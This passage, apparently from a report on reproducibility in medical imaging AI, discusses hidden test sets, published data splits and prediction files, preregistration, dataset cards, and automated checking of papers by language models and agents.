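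Repeated attempts weaken the protection that a hidden test set provides. Suppose twenty equally good models, each with a true accuracy of 0.80 and independent errors, are scored on a hidden test set of 100 cases, like the one run by the Radiological Society of North America. By the calculation in the first section, the best would score about 0.875. An organiser can prevent most of this inflation by allowing only one or two submissions, or by showing teams only their scores on a separate set until the competition ends.

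A hidden test set does not remove source confounding if its images come from the same hospitals as the training images. Outsiders also cannot check it for wrong labels or duplicates, so they have to trust the organiser, which makes the organiser's disclosures more important. The MICCAI template is useful here because it commits organisers to a measure and a ranking method before they see any results.

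### Released splits and predictions

Authors can publish a data split as a small file listing the images in the training, validation and test sets. If the image names include patient numbers, readers can check in seconds whether any patient appears in more than one set, and if the images are public, they can search for copies. Under item 19 of CLAIM, authors who share a dataset should also share its splits. Authors who make their own split of someone else's dataset need to do the same, because a later team cannot rebuild a random split without the seed and the exact program.

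A file of predictions is just as easy to publish. The official test set of ChestX-ray14 has 25,596 images, so a network's predictions for all 14 findings are 358,344 numbers, or a few megabytes. Readers could use them to recalculate the scores, as with the file that critics proposed for Google's breast cancer study. If two teams released their predictions, readers could also count the cases that only one network got right. Christodoulou and colleagues had to estimate this number because papers so rarely report it. None of the three main checklists requires authors to publish a prediction for each case. STARD-AI comes closest, with an item on whether the system's outputs are stored and open to auditing.

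The two files complement each other, because a reader could not tell from a list of images that a team had left out nine findings. Even with both files, a reader could not tell that the team had chosen its network based on the network's test score.

Authors could also, with little extra work, report the score of a classifier that sees only the file header or the image dimensions, like those in the mammography study, as the first row of their results table. A high score would suggest source confounding, though a low one would not rule it out.

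### Preregistration and dataset cards

In a preregistered study, researchers publish their plan before they run the analysis, so readers can tell which labels, thresholds and measures they chose in advance. For a registered report, reviewers also assess the plan, and the journal commits to publishing the results whatever they are. Tugba Akinci D'Antonoli, a radiologist in Basel, recommended registered reports at the 2026 congress because journals tend to reject studies that merely confirm or refute an earlier result. Radiology journals have not adopted them on a large scale.

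Preregistration works less well for public benchmarks than for clinical trials. In a trial, the outcomes do not exist when the researchers write the plan. But the test labels of ChestX-ray14 have been public for years, so a team could see its network's scores and then register the five findings it prefers. A preregistered plan is therefore much more convincing if the test images are new or hidden.

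The Radiological Society of North America publishes dataset cards, standard forms that both people and programs can read. One of them describes the five public X-ray collections used by Murphy, Venkatesh and colleagues (2022), in *Radiograph Classification Study Dataset and Splits*. It has fields for how the team sampled and divided the images, how images relate to one another and where the labels may be wrong. It also links to the team's code and split files.

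The most unusual field is for missing information. On this card, it records that the article does not give the exact sizes of the training, validation and test sets for two of the collections. Recording the gap is much more useful than leaving it out, because a later researcher then knows to look in the split files. But the card describes the test sets only as "held-out" and does not mention whether the split was by patient. The card would be a good place to list known duplicates and shared patients, provided that it is included with every copy of the dataset.

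### Automated checking

Checking papers by hand takes far too long for a field that publishes thousands a year. Koçak and colleagues suggest that language models could help score papers against CLAIM and make the judgements more consistent. *Bridging the Reproducibility Divide* used an automated keyword search to cover thousands of papers. The search was right about code sharing in 87% of the 30 papers that the team read, but it only looked for links and did not test the code.

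Having AI agents download a paper's code, run it and compare the scores would be a stronger test. Agents would lack the same material that human researchers do, and could attempt an exact rerun of at most five of the 80 studies in the *Journal of Digital Imaging*. A rerun also does not reveal leakage, so an agent would find more errors if it first compared the patient IDs in the training and test sets, searched for copied images and trained a classifier on the file headers. For public datasets, the authors would need to share only the split for an agent to run these checks.
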